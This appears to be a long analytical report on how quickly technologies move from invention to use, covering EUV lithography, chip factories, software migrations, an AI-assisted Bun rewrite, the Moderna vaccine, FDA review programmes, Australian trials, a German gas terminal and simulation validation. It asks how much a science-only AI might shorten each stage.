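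Few people wanted extreme ultraviolet lithography at first. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, reports that reviewers rejected an AT&T proposal in 1986 partly because they thought nobody would ever need lines 100 nanometres wide. Kinoshita (2005), in *History of extreme ultraviolet lithography*, says that the Japanese and American work began independently. This suggests that several good researchers could have had the idea at the time, so an AI might not have come up with it many years earlier.

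The first commercial products with EUV-made chips appeared in 2019, 35 years after Kinoshita began. Solving four technical problems took much of that time.

| Problem | Early progress | Position in the 2000s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors | First images in 1986 | Progress on coatings in 2000, doubts about lifetime in the mid-2000s | The German company Zeiss made good enough optics |
| Light source | Demonstration with a laser in the early 1990s | Too weak and unreliable in 2009 | 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour |
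| Masks | Kinoshita's proposals in 1989 | Defects still a problem in 2009 | In commercial use by 2019 |
| Resist | Kinoshita's proposals in 1989 | Not sharp or sensitive enough in the mid-2000s | In commercial use by 2019 |

The light source was the hardest part to develop. The machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second and hits each one twice, which turns the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. *Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), published by the machine's Dutch maker, ASML, quotes an engineer who says that early success misled the team into expecting an easier job. With better calculations, the team might have realized its mistake sooner, but it would still have had to build and run each new version.

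### Money, suppliers and customers

Some of the delay came more from funding than from physics. The US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the mid-1990s, just as the work needed more money. Intel, the American chipmaker, paid to keep the researchers together and then led a group of companies that committed $250 million in 1997. Intel's money probably prevented a long interruption, but VerWey doesn't say how much work stopped in the meantime.

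Chipmakers also needed EUV less urgently than the original plans assumed. The industry had expected to need a new kind of lithography by 2005, but engineers found ways to print finer lines with the older deep-ultraviolet machines. ASML estimates that a later generation of chips takes 34 lithography steps on those machines and nine with EUV. The older method was slow and expensive, but it allowed chips to keep improving while EUV was delayed.

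ASML makes only about 15% of each machine and depends on some 5,000 suppliers. Their parts had to work together before ASML could sell a useful machine. By 2012, ASML was short of cash, and its three main customers agreed to invest in the company and pay for more research. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC, the largest Asian chipmakers, committed $1 billion each. ASML then bought Cymer, the American company developing the light source.

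ASML delivered its first pre-production EUV machine to Samsung in 2010, but Samsung did not sell a phone with EUV-made chips until nine years later. During those years, ASML was still raising the power of the light source. Chipmakers also had to adapt their masks, resists and design software, and each change affected the others. Hofman reports that these adaptations took one or two generations of chips.

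If AI had made the work up to 1990 instant, the project would have taken 29 years instead of 35, making it 1.2 times as fast. A better light source could have saved about as much time. If the 2010 machine had had enough power, and chipmakers had still needed five years to learn to use it, production would have begun in 2015 instead of 2019.

The people closest to extreme ultraviolet lithography were bad at predicting when it would reach volume production. An ASML research executive had expected this in 2006. In 2009, when the light source and masks were still causing trouble, Levinson (2009), in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography's path to manufacturing*, thought it could come as early as 2013.

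ASML's next machines have a higher numerical aperture, so light reaches the wafer from a wider range of angles. Raising the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 allows lines about 40% narrower. In 2022, ASML planned to ship the first machine for research at the end of 2023 and expected chipmakers to use the type in volume production in 2025. Intel received the first one in December 2023, but by the end of 2025 no chipmaker had announced volume production with it. The type therefore missed its 2025 target, even though ASML already had a working light source, experienced suppliers and willing customers.

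### Building a chip factory

A chipmaker that has the right machines still needs a factory. Builders put up a cleanroom, which keeps dust off the wafers, and connect it to supplies of pure water, gases and electricity. Engineers then install and adjust hundreds of machines. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and arrives in 40 containers. The company then runs test wafers through the whole process and corrects faults until enough chips work.

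The share of chips that work is the yield. If defects fall at random and any defect ruins a chip, the yield is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With one defect per square centimetre, 37% of one-square-centimetre chips work. Cutting defects to a tenth of that raises the yield to 90%. A chip of eight square centimetres would still have a yield of only 45%, so large chips need a much cleaner process.

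A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory. Making six corrections in a row and checking each one on finished chips would take about 18 months. Engineers save time by testing parts of the process separately and trying several corrections at once. An AI that found the cause of a fault sooner could save whole rounds of testing, but it could not move wafers through the factory much faster.

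Three TSMC factories show how much construction times can differ within one company.

| Factory | Construction began | Volume production began | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (Fab 18, first phase) | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | 2.3 |
| Kumamoto, Japan | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2.7 |
| Phoenix, Arizona (first factory) | April 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.6 |

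TSMC announced the Arizona factory in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, but production began in late 2024. The Japanese factory makes less advanced chips, so the fairest comparison is between Arizona and Taiwan.

TSMC's Arizona factory took over a year longer than its Taiwanese one, even though the Taiwanese factory had to introduce a new process and the Arizona factory used a version of one TSMC already knew well. Faster chip design would not have closed that gap. The pandemic and TSMC's inexperience in America may explain part of it, so a second Arizona factory could be quicker.

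### What histories of winners leave out

Gross and colleagues deliberately chose successes, so their study, like the surveys of crop developers, leaves out failures. This choice can also make progress seem to speed up. They found that newer products generally spread faster, but warned that their sample was too small to confirm a trend. A product from 1988 could appear in a 2018 study of successes only if it had succeeded within 30 years, while the car had 133 years to do so. The sample therefore leaves out slower inventions from the 1980s that may still succeed. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases.

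A history of chipmaking that starts from today's EUV machines and works backwards would also leave out the work on methods that companies abandoned. In 1997, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to existing lithography, behind methods that used X-rays, electrons and ions. IBM and NTT spent years on the X-ray method before giving it up, and Nikon abandoned its electron-beam project in 2005.

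An AI that had identified the best method in 1997 would certainly have saved money. It would have saved time only if companies had believed it and moved their engineers to EUV sooner. ASML assigned only a small team to its first prototype in 2001, so a larger team might have helped. But a keynote speaker at a 2005 conference predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV, which was a reasonable view given the technical problems at the time.

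## Software: release and usage data

A software company can make a million copies of a finished program in minutes, whereas a chipmaker needs years to build a factory. Most programs also need no licence from a regulator. The remaining delay comes mostly from checking the code and getting people to switch to it.

### From written code to a retired version

A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. They look for mistakes and for code that others will struggle to maintain. Automatic tests check that the change works with the rest of the program, and the team then merges it into the shared code. A release bundles many merged changes into a numbered version, which users may install immediately, years later or never. Developers can retire the old version only when few people still depend on it, and until then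 they have to fix security faults in both the old and new versions.

### Updates that take weeks

The last steps are fastest for web browsers. Google Chrome checks for updates automatically, downloads them in the background and switches to the new version when the user restarts it. In 2021, Google began releasing a major version every four weeks, and most users get each one within weeks. Updates are free and nearly all web pages still work afterwards, so Google doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

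Google usually sends a new version to a small share of users first and watches for crashes, so part of those weeks is testing. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed by then, and many needed repair by hand. Sending the update to 1% of the machines first would probably have exposed the fault within minutes.

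### Three migrations that took years

| New version | Available from | More than half of use | Approximate years | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | December 1995 (specification) | March 2026, among Google's users | 30 | Incompatibility, waiting for others, no gain to the one who moves |
| Python 3 | December 2008 | By 2017, in a survey of developers | Under 9 | Incompatibility, waiting for others |
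| Windows 11 | October 2021 | Mid-2025, by web use | Under 4 | Old hardware, little gain |

Every device on the internet needs an address, and the older Internet Protocol, IPv4, has only about four billion. Engineers designed IPv6 to provide far more. According to *Whatever happened to IPv6?* (Huston, 2025), nobody in the early 1990s could imagine the switch to IPv6 taking more than five years. Huston is chief scientist at APNIC, which hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

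Just under 6% of Google's users connected over IPv6 at the end of 2014, and 10% did a year later (van Beijnum, *IPv6 celebrates its 20th birthday by reaching 10 percent deployment*). The share first passed 50% on 28 March 2026 (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*). But it had already reached 49.56% in June 2025, so it had hardly grown in nine months.

Other measures of IPv6 use are lower. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the share at 42% of the world's internet users, with each country weighted by its online population. IPv6 carries about 40% of traffic at the network company Cloudflare, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services*. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026) reports a share of only about 10% at an exchange in Seattle where networks swap traffic.

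Part of the gap comes from where people measure. In a comment on APNIC's article, Jordi Palet notes that large content companies keep copies of popular videos close to viewers, so an exchange may carry a video once while thousands of people watch it over IPv6. He also thinks the true worldwide IPv6 share could be 65% to 75%, because Google's figures leave out China. That seems too high, since APNIC's estimate includes China and is still lower than Google's.

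APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024) explains why the move to IPv6 has been slow. A device that uses only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so networks have to run both. IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, so a company that paid to switch gained little. Software developers had no reason to support IPv6 until operating systems did, and internet providers had no reason to offer it until programs and devices used it.

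Meanwhile, instead of moving to IPv6, providers let several devices share one IPv4 address, and by 2024 an average of seven devices shared each one. A provider could do this without waiting for anyone else. Adoption of IPv6 sped up only after the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011 and new mobile networks made it cheap to run both protocols. Newer companies such as India's Reliance Jio also had no old equipment to protect. Ford puts the IPv6 share at 72% in India but only 10% in Spain, although the technology is the same in both.

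The engineers behind IPv6 wanted it to let the internet keep growing and to replace IPv4. John Curran, who runs the North American address registry, regards it as a success because it absorbed growth in mobile and cloud networks, according to the Internet Society's *IPv6 just turned 30 and still hasn’t taken over the world*. That is fair for the first aim, but IPv6 has not replaced IPv4, and a website that dropped IPv4 today would lose around half its visitors. A straight line through APNIC's figures for IPv6 use since 2020 reaches 100% in late 2045.

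The developers of the programming language Python had more control over the migration to Python 3, because they could stop maintaining Python 2. Python 3 included changes that broke existing programs. Some caused an obvious error, but with others a program could keep running and produce different results. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3. Programs also depend on libraries, which are collections of code that other people maintain. A company whose program used 20 libraries had to wait for the slowest one to support Python 3, or replace it.

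Python's developers planned to end support for Python 2 in 2015 but postponed the date to 2020. In the annual survey by the Python Software Foundation and the software company JetBrains, the share of respondents who mainly used Python 3 rose from 75% in 2017 to 84% in 2018 and 90% in 2019. The firm deadline probably helped, but most of the important libraries had also moved to Python 3 by then.

Windows 11 is much more compatible with older programs, and Microsoft offers it free to most owners of Windows 10. But it officially requires a particular security chip and a processor from roughly 2018 or later. According to StatCounter, which counts visits to websites, Windows 11 overtook Windows 10 in mid-2025, nearly four years after its release. Windows 10, which ran on most machines that already had Windows 7, overtook Windows 7 in only about two and a half years. Windows 10 still had about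 two-fifths of Windows use when Microsoft ended standard support for it in October 2025.

Old hardware only partly explains why people have not switched to Windows 11. In November 2025, Dell's chief operating officer estimated that 500 million computers were too old to run it and that another 500 million could run it but had not switched. Dell sells new computers, so it has an interest in the first number being high. The second number suggests that many people saw no reason to switch.

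### Twice the code, and the same reviewers

AI has greatly sped up the first step, writing code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in the tenth month. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from writing 21 pull requests a month to 44.

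AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, although the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so a typical company would probably gain less. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

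The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went without human review.

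The company was finishing more changes each month, but pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to completion than similar ones by the same developer. For time-to-impact, the longer time per change matters more than the higher monthly output, unless the useful change would otherwise have waited in a queue to be written.

Review practices vary widely in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations. People typically reviewed AI-assisted pull requests (proposed code changes) 8.1 percentage points less often than other pull requests. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source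 pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

Some projects refuse AI-written code. The programming language Zig bans it, and the volunteers who develop Zig value reviews partly as a way to train new contributors, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The team behind Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, made its own version of Zig that compiled Bun four times as fast, but said it would not offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig developer replied that the project would have had other reasons to reject it. In either case, other Zig users could not expect to get the faster version in the next release.

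### From code to releases and downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both increases applied to the same developers, each release would have involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have made releases larger or better, and some may never have reached users.

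The study of 802 developers helps explain the first gap, because code waiting for review can't be released. The second gap has more to do with users. They don't have more time to use apps when developers publish more of them, and most new apps compete with programs they already have.

Bun itself had a much larger gain. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rust automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers a year by hand. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in making Claude look good. But his estimate may be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes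 how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 or more because the old program keeps changing in the meantime.

Sumner first tried the method on three files. He then ran about 64 copies of Claude at once, some writing code and others looking for bugs in it. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks and were written in a language that worked with either version, so Claude could compare the new program with the old one without asking anyone what the program was supposed to do. At Anthropic's normal prices, the port would have cost about $165,000. The team later found and fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced.

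Anthropic began using the new version in its own programming tool on 17 June, about five weeks after the code was merged on 14 May. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of hundreds of Rust files in his copy of the tool. The stable release for everyone else came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, according to Bun (2026).

If porting by hand had taken a year and the same 14 weeks had followed, users would have waited about 15 months. They waited 109 days from the start, so the whole process was about 4.2 times as fast, although the translation was 33 times as fast. Amdahl's law predicts this when only one stage gets faster. The release also contained many new features and fixes, so the team did not need all of those 14 weeks to make the port safe.

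Bun avoided most of the delays that affected the other developers. One person could decide to merge a million lines without waiting for colleagues to read them all, and the tests replaced much of their review. The new version was meant to behave like the old one, so users didn't have to rewrite their own programs.

### Which migrations AI could now do

AI is most useful for a migration when one owner controls the code and good tests already define what the new version should do. Many conversions from Python 2 to Python 3 met both conditions. JPMorgan's trading system, Athena, had 35 million lines of Python, and the bank expected to miss the 2020 deadline. At Bun's cost per line, an AI could have converted it for about $11 million. The bank would still have needed to show that the new version produced the same prices, because an unnoticed change in how a program divides numbers could cost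 much more than the conversion.

Libraries would have been harder. AI could have prepared a Python 3 version of every popular library within months, but volunteers would have had to check each one and agree to maintain it. AI would probably still have saved years, since much of the delay came from work that nobody had found time to do.

For IPv6, an AI could rewrite programs that assume IPv4's shorter addresses and plan the settings for a company's network, but it could not give a Spanish internet provider a reason to pay for the change. The barrier to Windows 11 is partly Microsoft's choice, because many of the excluded computers can run it if their owners bypass the hardware check. Microsoft set the requirement for security, so an AI could help only by finding another way to provide the same protection that Microsoft would accept.

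Claude is not a science-only AI, but such an AI could probably do the same work, because translating code against a fixed set of tests needs little knowledge of people. A science-only AI would be less useful for a new app, where someone has to work out what users want.

### What usage data miss

Usage data come mostly from public networks and downloads. Athena would not appear in either, and StatCounter doesn't count a factory computer that never visits a website. Old versions probably stay in use longest on such private systems, so the public data make retirement look faster than it is. Surveys of Python developers have a similar weakness, since someone who maintains an old program inside a bank is less likely to answer than an enthusiast.

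The same gap could hide benefits from AI, because a company that uses AI to write a program for its own staff may never publish it. Flat downloads therefore don't prove that the extra code was useless. Downloads can also rise without new users, because companies' test systems often download the same library each time they run.

Counts of releases and installations don't measure quality either. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise as human review fell. But this measure excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that works today but that nobody understands well enough to change later.

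## Cases where testing or approval was deliberately shortened

Project records show how long a stage took, but not how much of that time was necessary. The best evidence on that comes from cases where the design task stayed much the same while the rules, funding or urgency changed. If a stage then got shorter, people could have removed at least part of the earlier delay without better science.

### The Moderna vaccine

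The American company Moderna makes vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Its Covid-19 vaccine makes a person's cells produce the virus's spike protein, so the immune system learns to recognise it. Many of the dates below come from Gigafact's *Did Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in two days*, PPD, which runs trials for drug makers, and the *Moderna Timeline* by Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm behind Moderna.

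| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From December 2015 | Moderna tests other mRNA vaccines in people |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
| 13 January | Moderna finalises the design |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for trials |
| 16 March | Phase 1 begins |
| 16 April | The US government commits up to $483 million |
| 1 May | Lonza, a Swiss manufacturer, agrees to help make up to a billion doses a year |
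| 29 May | Phase 2 begins |
| 27 July | Phase 3 begins |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first phase 3 results |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for authorisation |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use |
| Late May 2021 | Half of American adults are fully vaccinated, with any vaccine |

Design took two of the 342 days between the sequence and the authorisation. It was quick because much of the research was already done. Moderna had enrolled more than 2,000 people in nine earlier trials of mRNA vaccines. Government scientists had also spent several years working with the company on vaccines for other coronaviruses, according to Anthony Fauci, who then led the US infectious-disease institute (quoted in POZ's *FDA Authorizes Second US COVID-19 Vaccine*). The 342 days don't include those years, which a science-only AI might have shortened.

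Human trials and review took nine months, roughly six to nine years less than the seven to ten years an ordinary drug needs. Part of the time saved came from overlapping the phases. The FDA cleared phase 2 six days before Moderna announced any phase 1 results. By 11 June, Moderna had announced a phase 3 trial with 30,000 participants (24/7 Wall St., *Major Milestones in the Race to Vaccinate Every American Against COVID-19*, 2021), although phase 2 did not finish enrolling until 8 July.

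Moderna also prepared to manufacture the vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. It signed the Lonza agreement seven and a half months before authorisation, and by 5 January 2021 it had supplied 18 million doses, according to AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID-19 Vaccine Developments in 2021*. Taxpayers carried much of the risk. The German company CureVac reported only 48% efficacy for its own mRNA vaccine in 2021 and withdrew it, so the money spent early on Moderna's vaccine could easily have been lost.

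Moderna's phase 3 trial went quickly because Covid-19 was widespread and volunteers were eager. The company enrolled all 30,000 participants in under three months. Health Desk's *What do we know about the Moderna vaccine so far* reports 196 infections in the final analysis, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccinated group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same participants would have taken about ten times as long to reach that number.

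A trial of a vaccine this effective needs only about five infections by the standard formula for trial size, though the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. The FDA wanted firmer proof, and it also wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their second dose. The doses were four weeks apart, so this rule alone meant a three-month wait from the typical participant's first injection, however effective the vaccine was.

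The last saving came from rolling review, in which a company submits parts of its application as it finishes them. The FDA granted an emergency authorisation only 18 days after the formal application. Such an authorisation requires less evidence than a full licence, which followed in January 2022.

An ordinary drug for a chronic disease lacks most of these advantages. Patients are harder to find than healthy volunteers, the outcome may take years to appear, and no government pays for the factory in advance. Companies can still overlap phases if they are willing to lose more money on failures, and some drugs already get rolling review.

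The main risk to patients was an undetected side effect. About 15,000 people received the vaccine in the trial, so a side effect that affects one person in 5,000 could have appeared in none of them. Doctors later found rare cases of heart inflammation, mostly in young men. A longer trial of the same size would probably have missed these too.

Vaccinating people was slower at first than making the vaccine. Shipments began on 21 December, PharmTech reports, but the United States missed its goal of giving 20 million people a first dose of any vaccine by the end of the year, according to AJMC's *A Timeline of COVID-19 Developments in 2020*. Half of adults were fully vaccinated five months after the authorisation, which is very fast diffusion, though the vaccine was free and there was a pandemic.

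### Paying for faster reviews

The US also sped up drug reviews outside an emergency. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Approval had averaged about 31 months, and the fees were meant to pay for roughly 600 more staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

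The fees explain only part of the drop in approval times. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995) found that applications from 1987 took an average of 33 months and those from 1992 only 19, although companies submitted most of these before the fees began. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004) estimated that if the earlier trend had continued without the fees, approval would have taken 20.4 months in 2002 instead of 14.2. On that estimate, the fees shortened approval by about six months, with most of the reduction in the first five years.

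Whether the faster reviews harmed patients is disputed. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 3.10% in the eight years before the act to 3.47% in the eight years after it. The share rose from 1.56% in the first four years after the act to 5.34% in the next four. The FDA reasonably objected that there were too few withdrawals to compare four-year periods. More worryingly, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. GAO also found that some reviewers may have skipped training to meet the new goals.

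The fees mainly paid for more hours of reading and checking. A science-only AI could probably do some of that work, such as recalculating trial results and looking for inconsistencies in an application. It might have saved some of the same six months if the FDA had trusted its work.

### National priority vouchers

In June 2025, the FDA announced a faster review for selected drugs. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months, compared with six or more under other priority programmes. Companies submit material early, and the reviewers discuss it with a council of senior officials. The selection criteria include medical need, affordability and manufacturing in the United States.

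The agency awarded 22 vouchers. By mid-November 2026, it had approved 12 of the drugs and rejected one. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher. But that average is a poor measure of review time. One cancer drug got its voucher three days before approval, so the agency must have been reviewing it already. Another, Hernexeos, was approved 112 days after its voucher but only 44 days after filing (FDA, 2026).

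Hernexeos also had priority review, which normally takes about six months, so the voucher probably saved four and a half months. Wingrove and Abutaleb, in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*, report savings of eight months or more for several drugs. They describe a fertility drug that went through eight months of rolling review and was still waiting three months after the agency accepted its final application. Measuring review time from the final filing can leave out most of a review like that.

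The rejected drug was bitopertin, for a rare disorder that makes skin painfully sensitive to light. The decision took four months, and the reasons for it were already known when the FDA awarded the voucher, according to BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers*. CSPI cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology reviewers had to work only on this drug, so the voucher probably delayed other companies' drugs.

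Critics have two main objections. One is about safety. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* relays reports that reviewers were told they could skip critical steps. CSPI points to a study in which drugs approved through older expedited routes had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. Those drugs may also have differed from others in ways besides review speed, and the voucher drugs are too new for a similar comparison. Reviewers resisted at least some of the pressure. In January 2026, Reuters reported that they had delayed two voucher drugs over safety and efficacy concerns, including a patient's death.

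The other objection is political influence. Ten of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, according to CSPI, and many council members were political appointees. The FDA says its review teams remain independent and its standards haven't changed. Wingrove and Abutaleb report that one appointee, Tracy Beth Høeg, refused to approve the diabetes drug Tzield and raised safety objections at three council meetings. Agency staff approved it in June 2026, soon after she left. She may have been right about the drug, but her involvement is hard to reconcile with the FDA's claim that its review teams are independent.

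The FDA has awarded no vouchers since the commissioner who created them left in May 2026. In November, anonymous sources told Reuters that the agency had shelved the programme, while a spokesperson said work was continuing (BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*). Even if the programme survives, the FDA can't prioritise every drug. Better technical work on a drug would not have saved as much time, but AI that helped the reviewers might, and it could do so for every application.

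### Australia's notification scheme

Before a first human trial in the United States, a company needs clearance from the FDA and approval from an ethics board. Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, an ethics committee reviews both the science and the ethics, and the company then notifies the national regulator. Australian Clinical Trials' *Why conduct in Australia* describes a separate scheme in which the regulator also reviews the trial before it starts.

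Teslo says that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast, but her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. IFP, a think tank that wants similar rules in America, gives the most detailed comparison in *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026). It puts the time from choosing a drug candidate to the first dose at about 19 months in Australia and 26.5 in the United States. The difference of 7.5 months is a saving of 28%, compared with the roughly 50% that Teslo's claim implies.

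These numbers also come largely from interviews, and IFP's text gives a shorter time for the American process (18 to 24 months) than its chart does. Nobody seems to have compared similar drugs in the two countries, and companies may choose Australia for the drugs that suit its system.

It is more plausible that Australia halves only the last step, ethics approval and hospital contracts, which takes roughly six months after the FDA clears a trial, according to IFP. JETRO's *Guidebook for Clinical Trials in Australia* (2024) gives a minimum of three months for starting a private Australian site once the paperwork is ready. Avance Clinical's *Why Australia is the best place in the world* claims "often in under 5 weeks", but the company sells Australian trials. Neither figure establishes a typical time, so the evidence that Australia halves start-up is weak. The evidence that it saves several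 months is better, because companies spend their own money to run trials there.

Most of the gap comes from preparing evidence about how the company makes the drug, rather than from the FDA's 30-day review. American companies often validate every laboratory test and collect months of data on whether the drug stays stable in storage. An AI could help develop a test that now takes six months to a year, or predict how the drug will age. But Australia saves much of this time by requiring less evidence. The risk is that a manufacturing fault reaches the first volunteers. IFP reports no evidence of worse safety across more than 18,000 Australian trials, which is reassuring but isn't a direct comparison.

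FDA (2026) announced a pilot in September in which research institutions help companies prepare applications to start trials, and the agency reviews these applications in parts. The FDA will still decide whether each trial may start, so the pilot could add a layer of review instead of removing one.

### The Wilhelmshaven gas terminal

Germany bought more than half its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced plans for two terminals to import liquefied gas by sea. Builders started work at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, on 5 May. A ship that turns the liquid back into gas arrived in mid-December, and the first gas entered the grid on 21 December, less than ten months after the announcement.

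A special law that took effect on 1 June let authorities waive the environmental impact assessment that federal law otherwise required. It also relaxed procurement rules, cut the public's time to inspect plans and object from about two months to two weeks, and sent lawsuits straight to the highest administrative court. Objections could not stop construction while a case continued.

Lithuania's floating terminal at Klaipėda gives a rough idea of how much time Germany's waivers saved. It opened in December 2014, 33 months after the developer signed the lease for its ship. Germany took under eight months from the same point, about 25 fewer. But Lithuania had to wait for a shipyard to build its ship, while Germany chartered an existing one and added a berth to an existing jetty, so the waivers saved less than 25 months. Skipping the environmental assessment alone could still plausibly have saved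 a year, because wildlife surveys often have to cover every season.

Germany accepted higher spending and less scrutiny to open the terminal sooner. The budget for all its floating terminals more than doubled during 2022, to over €6 billion. Environmental groups objected to the chlorine-based chemicals that the ship released near a protected coast. A better design might have avoided those chemicals, but it would not have opened the terminal sooner. The energy company Uniper had planned a similar terminal there years earlier but dropped it because too few customers wanted the capacity.

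### Whether emergencies prove anything about ordinary projects

Sceptics can fairly object that people remember the emergencies in which haste worked, and that haste works best under easy conditions. There is still no HIV vaccine, despite urgency and funding since the 1980s. Germany used the same special law for a terminal at Mukran, on the island of Rügen, but that terminal took until 2024. It needed an undersea pipeline of about 50 kilometres and faced strong local opposition.

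The objection is weaker for the user fees, which covered most new drugs, including difficult ones. But they also saved much less time, about six months. A drug that gained as much from a voucher as Hernexeos did, and as much from starting in Australia as IFP estimates, would save about one year out of ten. New rules alone can probably save an ordinary drug closer to that one year than to the six to nine years saved on the vaccine.

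## Simulation compared with physical tests

The emergency cases saved time mostly by overlapping, reducing or skipping steps. A good enough simulation could instead replace some physical tests, and the gain from a science-only AI depends heavily on how often that is possible. Engineers and regulators have used simulations alongside physical tests for decades, so there is some evidence on how often simulations can replace them.

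### How engineers check a simulation

A simulation can be wrong because the program contains a mistake, because it solves its equations only approximately, or because the equations leave out something important. Engineers look for mistakes by running the program on simple problems with exact answers.

They then estimate the error from approximation. A program that calculates airflow divides the air into small cells, and smaller cells usually give a more accurate answer. Suppose it calculates a wing's drag as 108 units. Halving the width of the cells gives 102, and halving it again gives 100.5. Each change is a quarter of the one before, so the answer is approaching 100, and the last result is about 0.5 too high.

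The next check, validation, compares the result with a measurement. If a wind tunnel gives a drag of 97, accurate to within 1, smaller cells can't close the gap between the simulated and measured drag, so something must be wrong with the equations or with how engineers set up the comparison. Validation covers only the conditions that engineers measured. A program that matches the wind tunnel when the wing meets the air at an angle of up to 12 degrees may fail at 25 degrees, where the air can break away from the surface.

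FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends basing the amount of evidence on the risk, which depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that helps a company choose which heart valve to test first therefore needs less evidence than one that replaces the test. Mezher's *Computational modeling and simulation* (2022) reports that the draft version set out nine steps for this assessment.

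The guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, but not standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance with a similar risk-based approach for AI models that support decisions about drugs. The FDA might therefore accept a physics simulation written by an AI more readily than the AI's own prediction.

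### Virtual patients with diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose continuously and uses a program to control an insulin pump. In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal tests of such programs, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*.

The simulator tracks glucose as it moves between the gut, the blood and other tissues. In simplified form, it calculates

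change in blood glucose = glucose from the gut + glucose from the liver − glucose used by tissues − glucose lost in urine

This balance holds for everyone, but the rates differ between people, and researchers have to measure them. The simulator contains 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children, each with different rates based on the variation among real patients. It also simulates the errors of glucose sensors and insulin pumps.

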